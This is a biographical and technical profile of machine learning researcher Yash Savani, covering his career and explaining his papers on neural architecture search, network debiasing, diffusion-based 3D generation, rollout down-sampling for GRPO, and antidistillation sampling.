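# Yash Savani: from machine learning research in industry to Carnegie Mellon and AI safety

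## Who is Yash Savani, and what path led from Stanford to Carnegie Mellon?

Yash Savani is a machine learning researcher and a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Savani's first papers were on neural architecture search, which uses an algorithm instead of a human designer to choose the structure of a neural network. Savani's later papers are on generative models, which produce new text or images resembling their training data, and on making language models safer and harder to copy.

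Savani is best known for antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues introduced in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Many language models write out a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before the final answer. A competitor can train its own model on these traces, which costs far less than building an equally good model from scratch. This is called distillation. Antidistillation sampling changes the probabilities with which a model picks each next word, so that its traces make poor training material while the model stays useful to its ordinary users. Zico Kolter, Savani's doctoral adviser, put the idea more simply in a 2025 talk, also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*, when he asked whether one can create samples that are not much use for training.

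Savani wrote BANANAS (2021) with Colin White and Willie Neiswanger during his years at the start-up Abacus.AI. The paper presents a method for neural architecture search. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025), which he wrote with Yixuan Even Xu and others, is about reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives scores for them and changes to score higher. The paper proposes training on only some of those outputs.

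### Stanford and a drone company

Savani entered Stanford in September 2013 and left in June 2017 with a BS in computer science and an MS in statistics. He began the master's in March 2015 and worked on both degrees at once for more than two years.

Savani's first laboratory job was in the summer of 2014, under Sebastian Thrun, the roboticist whose Stanford team had won a race for driverless cars in 2005. Savani worked on software for smart homes and improved the results of the existing robotics pipeline by adding thermal image descriptors, which are short numerical summaries of what a heat-sensing camera picks up.

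That July, while still working the summer job, Savani co-founded Ebotic, a company in Palo Alto, and became its chief technology officer. Ebotic planned to build an intelligent drone platform. An international team combined flight control with deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) and SLAM, a technique by which a moving machine maps its surroundings while tracking its own position on the map. They wanted the drone to fly more steadily and be more aware of its surroundings. Savani worked there until December 2015.

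From July to September 2015, Savani was a research assistant in the laboratory of Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had co-founded the online course company Coursera. The project was a neural network designed to find objects in images and video and mark which pixels belonged to each. It combined a convolutional network, which scans a picture for local patterns, with an LSTM, which carries information forward from one item in a sequence to the next. Savani handled the system infrastructure and the CUDA code, the low-level code that runs the network on Nvidia's graphics chips.

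All of this was engineering, and no publication came of it. Savani's earliest papers date from 2019.

### Abacus.AI

Before that, Savani worked on software that analyzed news text from around the world. He improved its statistical models and its models based on graph theory (the mathematics of points and the links between them).

In April 2019 Savani joined RealityEngines.AI, later renamed Abacus.AI, as a machine learning engineer. The company sold a cloud service that let businesses build and run machine learning models on their own data without a large team of specialists. Savani built forecasting models there, along with models that predicted quantities and sorted items into categories, whose design was partly automated. Savani also built models that generated artificial examples to supplement a customer's limited data, and others that flagged unusual records.

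Savani became a research scientist at the company in May 2020 and stayed until May 2021. He was already doing research before he took that title, and had presented workshop papers on neural architecture search with White and Neiswanger in 2019. The Abacus research led to five conference papers in 2020 and 2021, four on architecture search and one on fairness. In the fairness paper, *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020), Savani, White and Govindarajulu looked for ways to reduce bias in an already trained network.

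Abacus.AI, a small company, had business reasons to share this work. It promised customers automatic model-building, so better methods were useful to it, and a paper at a selective conference is better evidence of competence than a sales page. The company explained its papers to non-specialists on its blog, released the debiasing code for anyone to use, and planned a social event in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. It probably also hoped to recruit people this way, though that is an inference from its habits.

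White co-authored all five papers from this period and was first author of three. Neiswanger co-wrote two of them, including BANANAS, which uses Bayesian optimisation, a way of choosing which experiment to run next when each one takes a lot of time or computation.

### Carnegie Mellon

Savani began the PhD in August 2021 under Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who is listed last on nearly everything Savani has published as a student. Kolter also leads the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report of the same news, adds that this committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

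Savani's stated interests came to include safety during the PhD. A profile still on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, was written in the second year of the PhD, so it dates from about 2022 or 2023. It lists theoretical deep learning and probabilistic modelling as Savani's current interests. Savani later described the doctorate as work with Kolter on steering the most advanced generative models towards "greater safety, robustness, and efficiency". Savani still uses differential geometry, stochastic differential equations and optimal transport, but now applies them to these goals.

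Three colleagues recur in the Carnegie Mellon papers. Marc Finzi worked with Savani and Kolter on a 2024 paper about diffusion models, a kind of image generator, and then on antidistillation sampling. Asher Trockman shares lead credit for antidistillation sampling and wrote a 2026 blog post with Savani defending it. Xu led the down-sampling paper with Savani. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), a sequel to the antidistillation work, has Xu as first author and Robey among the co-authors. Savani has also begun to work with people earlier in their careers. Karan Bania, a master's student in the university's machine learning department, describes working with him and Kolter on antidistillation sampling.

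From May to November 2025, Savani interned at Adobe Research, working on reinforcement learning for image generators. Savani was first author of the resulting paper, *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026), with seven Adobe researchers as co-authors. It is Savani's only recent paper that Kolter did not co-author.

The PhD appears to be unfinished. The latest dated evidence is the version of the fingerprinting paper in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, where Xu and colleagues list Savani at Carnegie Mellon. They note that Trockman is now at Google but include no similar note for Savani. There is no public record of a completed doctorate or a new post since.

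### Training, pretraining and post-training

Savani says the doctoral work applies to pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and controlled decoding. These are different points at which a researcher can change what a model does.

A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Data enters as numbers, each layer of the network multiplies and adds them using its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and hands the results to the next layer. Before training the weights are random, and so the output is useless. To improve it one needs a loss, a single number that is large when the output is bad. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

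$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the list of slopes that backpropagation computes, and $\eta$ for the step size.

With a single weight, one can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the model predicts $wx$, and the right answer is 6 when $x = 2$. If $w$ starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to $w$ is $2(wx - 6)x = -16$, so a step size of 0.05 raises $w$ by 0.8, to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6 and the error is 5.76. Further steps bring $w$ towards 3, where the error is zero. Training a large language model uses the same process with billions of weights and a vast number of examples, but the error never reaches zero.

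Ordinary training of this kind doesn't change the network's structure. A person normally chooses the number and types of layers, and how they connect, before training. Neural architecture search uses an algorithm to make those choices.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training a language model. The model is trained on a huge collection of text to predict, at every point, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If an update raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.25, the loss falls from about 1.61 to about 1.39. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, along with many habits that its developers might not have chosen.

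A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training is the later, smaller stage that teaches it to do so. One form is fine-tuning on examples, which uses the same loss as before but trains on a chosen set of good responses. Distillation usually works this way, with a student model learning from responses written by a teacher model. The other main form is reinforcement learning, which gives the model no example answer to imitate. The model writes several attempts, a program or a second model scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often easier than writing a perfect one.

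Decoding happens after training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a rule picks one. Antidistillation sampling changes that rule and leaves the teacher's weights as they are. The resulting text harms anyone who fine-tunes a student model on it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which Savani also co-wrote, instead intervenes in the first stage of training.

### Reading the author list

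Almost all of Savani's work is joint, so any judgement about what Savani did has to start from the order of names. Machine learning papers order authors by role, while papers in mathematics and much of theoretical computer science list them alphabetically. The first author normally did the largest share of the work, running the experiments and writing most of the text, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. Those in the middle contributed less, which may mean anything from a key idea to a few experiments. Where two people did comparable amounts, asterisks and a note on the title page mark them as equal contributors, and they share the credit of a first author.

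The title page of *Antidistillation Sampling* has asterisks beside Savani and Trockman to mark equal contribution, and *Not All Rollouts are Useful* has them beside Xu and Savani. Citations rarely include these marks. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists all eight antidistillation authors in its bibliography without asterisks, and when Xu and colleagues refer to the method in their text, they write only "Savani et al." This leaves out Trockman's equal contribution, and Savani's is left out in the same way when someone cites the other paper under Xu's name.

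By this custom, Savani has led or jointly led five papers: the 2020 fairness paper, the 2024 diffusion paper, the two 2025 papers with asterisks, and the Adobe paper. Savani's name comes last on three of the four architecture search papers, probably because the names run from the largest contribution to the smallest, with White first. On a university paper, last place would suggest the supervisor, but Savani had joined the company as an engineer and had no earlier publications. On *Safety Pretraining*, Savani is fifth of ten, and the position alone doesn't show which part of the work was Savani's.

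## What did the Abacus.AI papers show?

Four of the five papers from Savani's Abacus.AI years are about neural architecture search (NAS), and all four deal in some way with the amount of computation it requires. A NAS algorithm normally has to train a network design to measure its accuracy, so it can try only a tiny share of the possible designs.

The experiments mostly used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The algorithms designed only a cell, which is a small block of connected operations, and the full network consisted mainly of copies of that cell in a row. Even so, one popular search space (the set of designs an algorithm may pick from) contains about $10^{18}$ designs. It is called DARTS, after the 2018 search method that introduced it. In *BANANAS* (2019), White, Neiswanger and Savani searched this space by training 100 designs. This took 11.8 days of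 computing on a graphics chip, or almost three hours per design, even though they trained each one for only 50 passes over the data, compared with 600 for the final network.

Comparing two search algorithms takes even more computation, because both depend on chance and so each must be run many times. Researchers elsewhere had built benchmarks to avoid most of this work. For NASBench-101, they trained about 423,000 designs in advance and published the results, so that an algorithm under test can look up a design's error instead of training it. NASBench-201 does the same for 15,625 designs on three sets of images. According to *Local Search is State of the Art for Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks* (2020), a post on the Abacus.AI blog, these benchmarks cut the time for an experiment from days on a graphics chip to minutes on an ordinary processor.

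### BANANAS

BANANAS uses cheap predictions to decide which designs are worth the expensive training. It works like this:

1. Train a few randomly chosen designs and record their errors.
2. Train an ensemble of small neural networks (five in the paper's tests) to predict a design's error from a description of the design.
3. Take the best designs found so far and randomly change one operation or one connection in each, to produce a pool of new candidates.
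4. Predict the error of every candidate and choose one by a rule called independent Thompson sampling.
5. Train the chosen design, add its error to the results and go back to step 2.

The rule in step 4 makes use of the fact that the small networks disagree. For each candidate $a$, their predictions have an average $\hat f(a)$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(a)$, which is large when the networks disagree a lot. The algorithm draws one random number per candidate,

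$$\tilde f(a) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\hat f(a), \hat\sigma(a)^2\big),$$

and trains the candidate with the lowest draw. Suppose the networks predict an error of 6.0% for one candidate, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.2% for another, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The second looks worse on average, but it gets the lower draw about 31% of the time. The search therefore spends most of its budget on designs that look good and some of it on designs that it knows little about.

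White and colleagues tested the parts of this combination of Bayesian optimisation and a neural predictor one by one, but did not claim to have invented it. Ensembles gave more reliable uncertainty estimates than a Bayesian neural network, a single network that keeps a range of plausible values for each weight. Small changes to good designs gave better candidates than 1,000 random designs did. The rule for choosing among candidates mattered less than the other parts. They then ran the 18 most promising combinations 500 times each, in case the parts interacted, and the same combination performed best.

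The main new idea in the paper is the path encoding, a way of describing a design to the predictor. A NASBench-101 cell has an input, an output and up to five nodes between them, each of which performs one of three operations. The usual way to describe a cell is to number the nodes and list which pairs are connected. But the numbering is arbitrary, so one design can have several descriptions. A single connection also means little by itself, because a connection into a node is useless if nothing leads from that node to the output.

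The path encoding lists the routes that data can take from input to output. Every possible sequence of operations gets one yes-or-no feature. One route goes straight from input to output, three pass through a single operation, nine pass through two, and so on up to five:

$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364$$

Most of these features rarely occur. Routes through all five middle nodes account for 243 of the 364, but when White and colleagues generated 100,000 random designs, only about one in 6,500 contained such a route. BANANAS did no worse with only the 20 features for the shortest routes, fewer than the 26 numbers in the usual description. Dropping some of the long routes even improved the results. White and colleagues think the predictor, given all 364 features, learns accidental patterns from routes that rarely appear in its training data. However, two different designs can contain exactly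 the same routes, and the predictor then can't tell them apart.

Savani was the last of four authors on a follow-up paper. *A Study on Encodings for Neural Architecture Search* (White, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2020) compared eight encodings, testing each one in three steps of a search: drawing a random design, altering a design and training a predictor. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, cites the 2020 paper's finding that each of these steps may work best with a different encoding.

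On NASBench-101, White, Neiswanger and Savani gave each method 150 evaluations and averaged the results over 200 runs. BANANAS had a mean test error of 5.92%, compared with 6.11% for an evolutionary method and 6.34% for random search. On the DARTS search space, the best design BANANAS found had a mean error of 2.64% over five training runs. The researchers also retrained the published designs of two rival methods on their own hardware and got errors of 2.68% for DARTS and 3.08% for ASHA, which stops unpromising training runs early.

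BANANAS has a clear lead over ASHA but not over DARTS. A difference of 0.04 percentage points is four photographs in CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000, and the authors report only that separate BANANAS searches agreed to within 0.1 points. BANANAS also used 11.8 days of computing, compared with five for DARTS. The paper does show that a fairly simple predictor, with a good description of each design, could match the best methods of the time.

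### Local search

White, Nolen and Savani (2020) next examined whether NAS needed such complex methods. In *Local Search is State of the Art for NAS Benchmarks*, they tested a method that fits in five lines of code. It starts from a random design and tries every neighbour, meaning every design that differs from it by one operation or one connection. It then moves to the best neighbour, repeating this until no neighbour is better. That last design is a local minimum, which may not be the best design overall. They also used two small variants. One moves as soon as it finds a better neighbour, and the other continues from the second-best design after reaching a local minimum.

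They ran every algorithm 200 times on NASBench-101 and on the three image datasets of NASBench-201. Local search performed best on all four, ahead of BANANAS and several other complex methods.

To explain this, White and colleagues worked out how many local minima a search space should have. Let $n$ be the number of designs and $s$ the number of neighbours of each. Let $p(x)$ describe how common an error of $x$ is among all designs, and $q(x,y)$ how likely it is that a neighbour of a design with error $x$ has error $y$. The expected number of local minima is then

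$$n \int p(x) \left( \int_x^\infty q(x,y)\, dy \right)^{s} dx.$$

The inner integral is the chance that one neighbour is worse than the design. Raising it to the power $s$ gives the chance that all the neighbours are worse.

In the simplest case the errors are random numbers between 0 and 1, and neighbours have nothing in common. A NASBench-201 cell has six connections with five possible operations on each, which makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ designs. Changing one of the six connections to one of its four other operations gives 24 neighbours. A design is a local minimum if it has the lowest error in a group of 25, itself and its neighbours, and with random errors the chance of that is 1 in 25. The formula agrees:

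$$15{,}625 \int_0^1 (1-x)^{24}\, dx = \frac{15{,}625}{25} = 625$$

With 625 places to get stuck, local search would rarely find the best design. But real neighbouring designs tend to have similar errors, so a step to a better design usually leads towards others that are better still. The authors estimated this similarity in NASBench-201, and their equations then predicted the performance of local search on the real data fairly well.

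On the DARTS search space, local search did worse than random search. Its best design had an error of 3.49%, compared with 3.29% for random search in the original DARTS paper. With shorter training and twice as many designs, its error was 3.93%. Each design in this space has 136 neighbours, so 100 evaluations were not enough to complete one round of the search. The authors concluded that the existing benchmarks might be too small to show which NAS methods are good, since local search won on all of them but lost to random search on a space of realistic size.

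This is a fair warning, but the evidence for it was thin. White and colleagues ran local search on DARTS only once at each training length, and the algorithm never finished its first round.

Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues in the Netherlands independently reached a similar view of local search in *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020), posted shortly before White, Nolen and Savani's paper. They searched for networks that were accurate and took little computation to run, and built two new benchmarks with more than 200,000 designs for the purpose. On these benchmarks, local search clearly beat random search and came close to the best evolutionary algorithms. On NASBench-101, however, they found almost no difference between any of the methods, including random search. This also suggests that NASBench-101 is a poor test of a search algorithm,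 at least when the goal is to limit computation as well as improve accuracy.

### From small benchmarks to noisy training

White, Nolen and Savani published the paper at a conference the following year with a new title and a different main argument. In *Exploring the loss landscape in neural architecture search* (2021), they argued that much of the difficulty of NAS comes from noise in training. A network starts from random weights, so the same design reaches a slightly different accuracy each time someone trains it. A search algorithm may then move to a design that scored well only by chance.

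NASBench-201 contains three training runs of every design, which let the authors measure this. They started local search from each of the 15,625 designs three times over. The first time, they used the average of a design's three results, which removes some of the noise. The second time, they used one of the three results at random, which is the normal way to use the benchmark. The third time, they replaced the results with random numbers. For CIFAR-10, White and colleagues found:

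| Error used for each design | Local minima | Starting designs from which the search reached the best design |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One training run, chosen at random | 55 | 6.7% |
| Random number | 616 | 0.7% |

The 616 local minima in the last row are close to the 625 that the theory predicts. The first two rows support the new argument, because averaging three runs made the search about seven times as likely to reach the best design. The abstract calls the landscape with minimal noise "near-convex", meaning that it is almost a single bowl. That seems generous, because the landscape has 21 local minima and more than half of all starting points still lead to the wrong one.

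The authors recommended that researchers make training more consistent and compare every new NAS method with local search. They suggested that earlier methods may have needed their complexity mainly to cope with noise. The exception was the hardest image set in NASBench-201, where every algorithm did worse with the averaged results. The authors attributed this to how noisy those results were to begin with.

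The new version also reported better results for local search on DARTS. By then a benchmark called NASBench-301 could predict the error of any design in that space. With 300 evaluations and as little noise as possible, local search beat every other method in the comparison, including BANANAS. With the normal amount of noise, it did about as well as Bayesian optimisation. Local search therefore probably failed in 2020 more because it was limited to 100 evaluations than because the space was large, although predicted errors may be easier to search than real ones.

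The number of evaluations may also explain why the papers rank the two methods differently. The final version of the BANANAS paper (White, Neiswanger and Savani, 2021), published at the AAAI conference, ranks BANANAS first on NASBench-101 after 150 evaluations, with an error of 5.923%, and local search second, with 5.932%. The 2021 local search paper, which also used averaged training results for this comparison, ranks local search ahead on the same benchmark after 300 evaluations. A predictor should help most when the algorithm can run few evaluations. But the gap in the BANANAS paper is less than one photograph in 10,000, so for practical purposes the two methods tied, and local search is far simpler.

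The last of the four NAS papers, *NAS-Bench-x11 and the Power of Learning Curves* (Yan, White and colleagues, 2021), introduced three benchmarks that predict a design's accuracy after every pass over the training data, with realistic noise. Earlier benchmarks mostly gave only the final accuracy. The new ones let researchers test algorithms that judge a design from the early part of its training, and Yan, White and colleagues found that adding this ability improved both BANANAS and local search. Savani was third of four authors and had moved to Carnegie Mellon by the time the paper came out.

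### Making a trained network fairer

Savani and colleagues found in their 2020 fairness paper that a network's random starting weights can also change its bias a lot while hardly changing its accuracy. One of their datasets came from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing campaign, and the task was to predict which customers would sign up. They trained the same network ten times from different random starting points. Its accuracy averaged 90.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. They also measured what share of the customers who signed up the network had identified. The gap in this share between customers over 25 and the rest had a standard deviation of 5.1 points.

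The paper is about what to do with such a network once it exists. Researchers already had methods that alter the training data or the training process, but these mean training again from scratch, which is expensive for a large model. Other methods correct the finished model's predictions and leave its weights alone. Savani and colleagues proposed adjusting the weights of the finished network, using a separate set of examples, and called this intra-processing. The aim was to maximise

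$$\phi = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } \mu < 0.05 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases) and $\mu$ is the size of the bias. The authors used three measures of bias, all of which compare how often the network gives a positive answer to members of two groups. Two of the three also take into account whether the answer was correct.

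Backpropagation can't maximise this score directly. The bias measures count yes-or-no decisions, so a tiny change in a weight usually leaves them unchanged and provides no useful gradient. The paper offers three alternatives. The simplest makes many versions of the network by multiplying every weight by a random number close to 1, then keeps the version with the best score. The second adjusts one layer at a time with an optimiser that doesn't need gradients. The third, adversarial fine-tuning, trains a second network to estimate the bias in a small batch of examples. This estimate has a gradient, so ordinary training can reduce the bias while keeping accuracy high.

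Savani and colleagues tested these methods on the bank data and on two other tables, one for predicting whether defendants would reoffend and the other whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They also used CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The network had to judge whether a person looked young or was smiling, and the two groups compared were people with lighter and darker skin. The new methods generally beat three existing ones that only correct predictions. All three new methods did well on the tables, though keeping the bias under the limit on new data was harder, which the researchers attributed to the small number of rows. On the photographs, adversarial fine-tuning tended to do better than the two simpler methods.

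The comparison somewhat favoured the new methods because they optimised the same score used to judge them, while each of the older methods targeted a single measure of bias. The new methods also need access to the network's weights, which someone using a model through another company's service doesn't have. The authors pointed out both differences and recommended the older methods when the weights are unavailable or computing time is limited.

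## What has Savani done on generative models and reinforcement learning?

At Carnegie Mellon, Savani worked first on computer vision, then on image generation and reinforcement learning. Much of this work, like the Abacus.AI papers, is meant to get the same result with less computation.

### Optical flow

Optical flow is the movement of every pixel between one video frame and the next, given as a horizontal and a vertical distance. RAFT, a leading method from 2020, starts with a guess and refines it repeatedly with a neural network. Training uses 12 rounds of refinement, and backpropagation has to keep the intermediate results of every round in memory. The number of rounds is also fixed in advance, so the estimate may still be changing when the network stops.

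Bai, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Equilibrium Optical Flow Estimation*, replaced the rounds with an equation. They looked for a fixed point, an estimate that a further round would leave unchanged:

$$z^* = f(z^*, x)$$

Here $x$ is the information from the two frames, $f$ is one round of refinement and $z^*$ is the final estimate. Suppose a round halves a number and adds 3. Starting from 0, repeated rounds give 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, slowly approaching 6. Solving $z = z/2 + 3$ gives 6 directly. With a neural network, the equation is too complicated to solve by hand, so the authors used a standard equation-solving algorithm, which needs fewer steps than repeating the rounds.

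Training also needs less memory, because the gradient depends only on the fixed point, not on the steps taken to reach it. The memory used for refinement fell by a factor of more than four. The finished model ran about 20% faster than a RAFT model of the same size. That figure includes the gain from starting with the previous video frame's solution, which made the new model about 1.6 times as fast.

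The gain in accuracy was smaller. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes not used in training, RAFT was badly wrong for 17.4% of pixels and the new model, at the same size, for 16.3%. On scenes from an animated film, the new model did slightly worse than RAFT. The authors then used the saved memory to train a larger network, which reached 13.5% on KITTI with a more accurate gradient. *TorchDEQ* (2023), a software library for this type of model, later reduced the error for the original-size model to 15.0%, so better training also accounted for some of the improvement.

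Savani was the third of four authors, after Bai and Geng, who contributed equally. Bai and Kolter had introduced deep equilibrium models, the general form of this idea, in 2019.

### Making 3D scenes with an image generator

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, guided by a text prompt. Researchers build one by adding random noise to real images and training a network to predict the noise they added.

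Savani, Finzi and Kolter (2024), in *Diffusing Differentiable Representations*, used such a model to make things other than flat images, without training it further. Their main example is a NeRF, a small neural network that stores a 3D scene. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density, which a computer can use to render the scene from any angle. The image generator can't produce the NeRF's weights, but it can evaluate the rendered views.

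Earlier methods such as Score Jacobian Chaining (SJC) used these judgements to search for the most likely scene. But the most likely image is often nothing like a typical one. For example, the most likely image of pure noise is uniform grey, which random noise almost never produces. The image generator in this paper works internally with $64 \times 64 \times 4 = 16{,}384$ numbers. If these are standard random noise, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$ from the most likely point. Searching for the most likely scene therefore tends to give smooth results with little detail or variety.

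Savani and colleagues instead followed the diffusion model's own path from noise to image, and translated each step into a change in the scene's parameters:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = (J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top \frac{dx}{dt}$$

The diffusion model gives the desired change in the image, $dx/dt$, and $J$ describes how the image changes with each parameter in $\theta$. The formula gives the change in parameters that comes closest to producing this change in the image. SJC leaves out the factor $(J^\top J)^{-1}$. For example, if raising a single parameter by 1 raises a pixel's brightness by 2, then $J = 2$. To raise the brightness by 1, the parameter should rise by 0.5, which is what the formula gives. Without the factor, the parameter would rise by 2 and the brightness by 4. A search for the most likely scene can still work with this error because it may reach the same peak by another route, but in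 sampling, an error along the way changes the result.

The matrix is too large to compute for a real scene, so Savani and his coauthors ran a short optimisation at every step instead. They also had to make the views consistent, because the image generator handles each view separately and may steer them towards images that no single scene could produce. To do this, they adapted RePaint, a method for filling in missing parts of images, which sometimes adds noise back so that later steps can correct inconsistencies.

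The main comparison used 2D images, each stored in a small network that turns pixel coordinates into colours. With 100 captions as prompts, the new method's images were about as good as those made directly by the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. For one prompt about an office cubicle, SJC produced eight very similar images from eight random starts, while the new method's images varied much more. The new method took 82 seconds to make eight images, compared with 694 for SJC and 39 for Stable Diffusion alone.

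This is good evidence that the method samples properly, but the authors acknowledge that the task has no practical use, since one could generate an image normally and then fit the small network to it. For 3D scenes, where the method would be useful, they showed a hamburger, a rose and a duck but did not measure quality. Each scene took about 24 minutes, compared with 34 for SJC. They also did not compare their method with those that fine-tune the image generator, some of which already produced varied, high-quality scenes.

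### Learning from only some of the answers

A rollout is one complete answer that a language model writes during reinforcement learning. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the others:

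$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage $a_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how far one update can go. GRPO uses the group's average as the expected score, whereas PPO, an older method, needs a second network to estimate it.

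Generating the answers in bulk is efficient because a graphics chip can work on hundreds at once. Learning from them takes far more memory, because the chip has to hold the gradients and the optimiser's records as well as the weights. It also requires several chips to keep their copies of the model in sync. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on a model with three billion weights in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*. Going from 8 to 512 answers per chip cut the time to generate each token by a factor of 21, but the learning step ran out of memory above 32 answers per chip. Processing the answers in smaller batches, one after another, avoids this but is slow.

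Their method, PODS, generates many answers but trains the model on only the few whose scores have the largest variance, so the model learns from both clear successes and clear failures. Suppose three of eight answers are correct and score 1, the other five score 0, and PODS keeps four. It keeps two correct and two wrong answers, because their scores have a variance of 0.25, while three correct answers and one wrong one would have a variance of 0.19. PODS then recalculates the advantages from the four answers it kept, which gives +1 for the correct ones and −1 for the wrong ones. If only one of the eight had been correct, PODS would have kept that one and three wrong ones.

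With more than two possible scores, the best subset is less obvious, and checking every subset would take far too long. Xu and colleagues proved that there is always a best subset made up of only the highest and lowest scores, because any middling score can be swapped for a more extreme one without lowering the variance. The computer only has to sort the scores and try each way of dividing the subset between the top and the bottom.

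They tested PODS on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and multiple-choice chemistry questions. The speed-up is how much sooner PODS reached 99% of the best accuracy that ordinary GRPO achieved:

| Model | Task | Graphics chips | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | GSM8K | 1 | 2.0× |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | GSM8K | 1 | 3.0× |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | MATH | 1 | 2.0× |
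| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Chemistry | 1 | 1.8× |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | GSM8K | 8 | 1.7× |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GSM8K | 8 | 1.7× |

The tests on eight chips give the clearest comparison, because both methods generated 512 answers per prompt, and GRPO trained on all 512 while PODS trained on 128. The 3.0× result is less certain because GRPO trained on 8 answers per prompt in that test and PODS on 16, so batch size may explain part of the gap.

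In a separate test, the largest-variance rule beat both choosing answers at random and choosing them evenly across the range of scores. It also beat keeping only the highest-scoring answers, which gives the model no examples of what to avoid. Generating more answers helped up to about 64 per prompt, but beyond 128 the extra time outweighed the benefit.

All the models were small by 2025 standards, and every task had answers that a program could check. Xu and colleagues limit their claims to GRPO and note that other tasks, such as conversation, may behave differently. They also note that using the spare capacity for more prompts, with fewer answers to each, might bring similar gains. They published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning listed it as a poster the same year.

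### Credit for each step of an image

Savani's Adobe internship combined the two previous subjects, GRPO and image generation. The generators in this project were flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models. In training, researchers mix an image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At $t = 0.7$, for example, the mixture is 30% image and 70% noise. The network learns the direction from image to noise and generates an image by following that direction backwards in small steps.

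A flow model always turns the same starting noise into the same image, but reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to compare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Flow-GRPO* by adding randomness at each step, in a way designed to leave the overall distribution of images unchanged. They then scored each finished image against others for the same prompt and gave every step that produced it the same advantage.

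In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani and colleagues argue that this equal credit is misleading because early steps settle the layout of an image and late steps settle its fine detail. Equal credit also rewards an early mistake if a later step repairs it and the final image scores well.

Suppose the unfinished image scores 0.2 at the start, then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 after each of three steps. If 0.8 is above the group's average, Flow-GRPO makes all three steps more likely, even though the second made the image worse. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the new method, instead uses the gain from each step (+0.3, −0.1 and +0.4). These gains add up to 0.6, the improvement from 0.2 to 0.8, so the model can't increase its total by spoiling an image and then repairing it.

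The method scores an unfinished image by estimating how it would look when finished, using five quick denoising steps without added randomness. It adjusts each step's gain in score by subtracting the average gain and dividing by the standard deviation, both calculated across all steps of all images in the group. Early steps usually bring the largest gains, and this shared scaling keeps them large. When the authors scaled each step separately, training was slower but reached a similar final score.

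Simple gains also penalise a step that lowers the score now but makes a larger improvement possible later. The authors tried giving steps some credit for later gains, but this did not significantly improve the results. They cite a theorem under which maximising each gain in turn comes close to the best possible result, but they did not check that their scoring models meet its conditions.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several scoring models, including PickScore, which predicts which images people will prefer. The new method learned more per training step than Flow-GRPO in all four main comparisons and ended with a higher score in three. Savani and colleagues say that each step takes 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, because of the extra estimates and scoring, but that the method finishes 20–40% sooner because it needs two to three times fewer steps. However, their timings for one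 scoring model, ImageReward, show steps taking almost 3.8 times as long, and at that rate the same reduction in steps would not make training faster overall.

They also used GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. After training with PickScore at the generator's usual setting for how closely it follows prompts, the new method scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO 0.68, compared with 0.63 before training. With that setting turned down, both methods scored 0.60.

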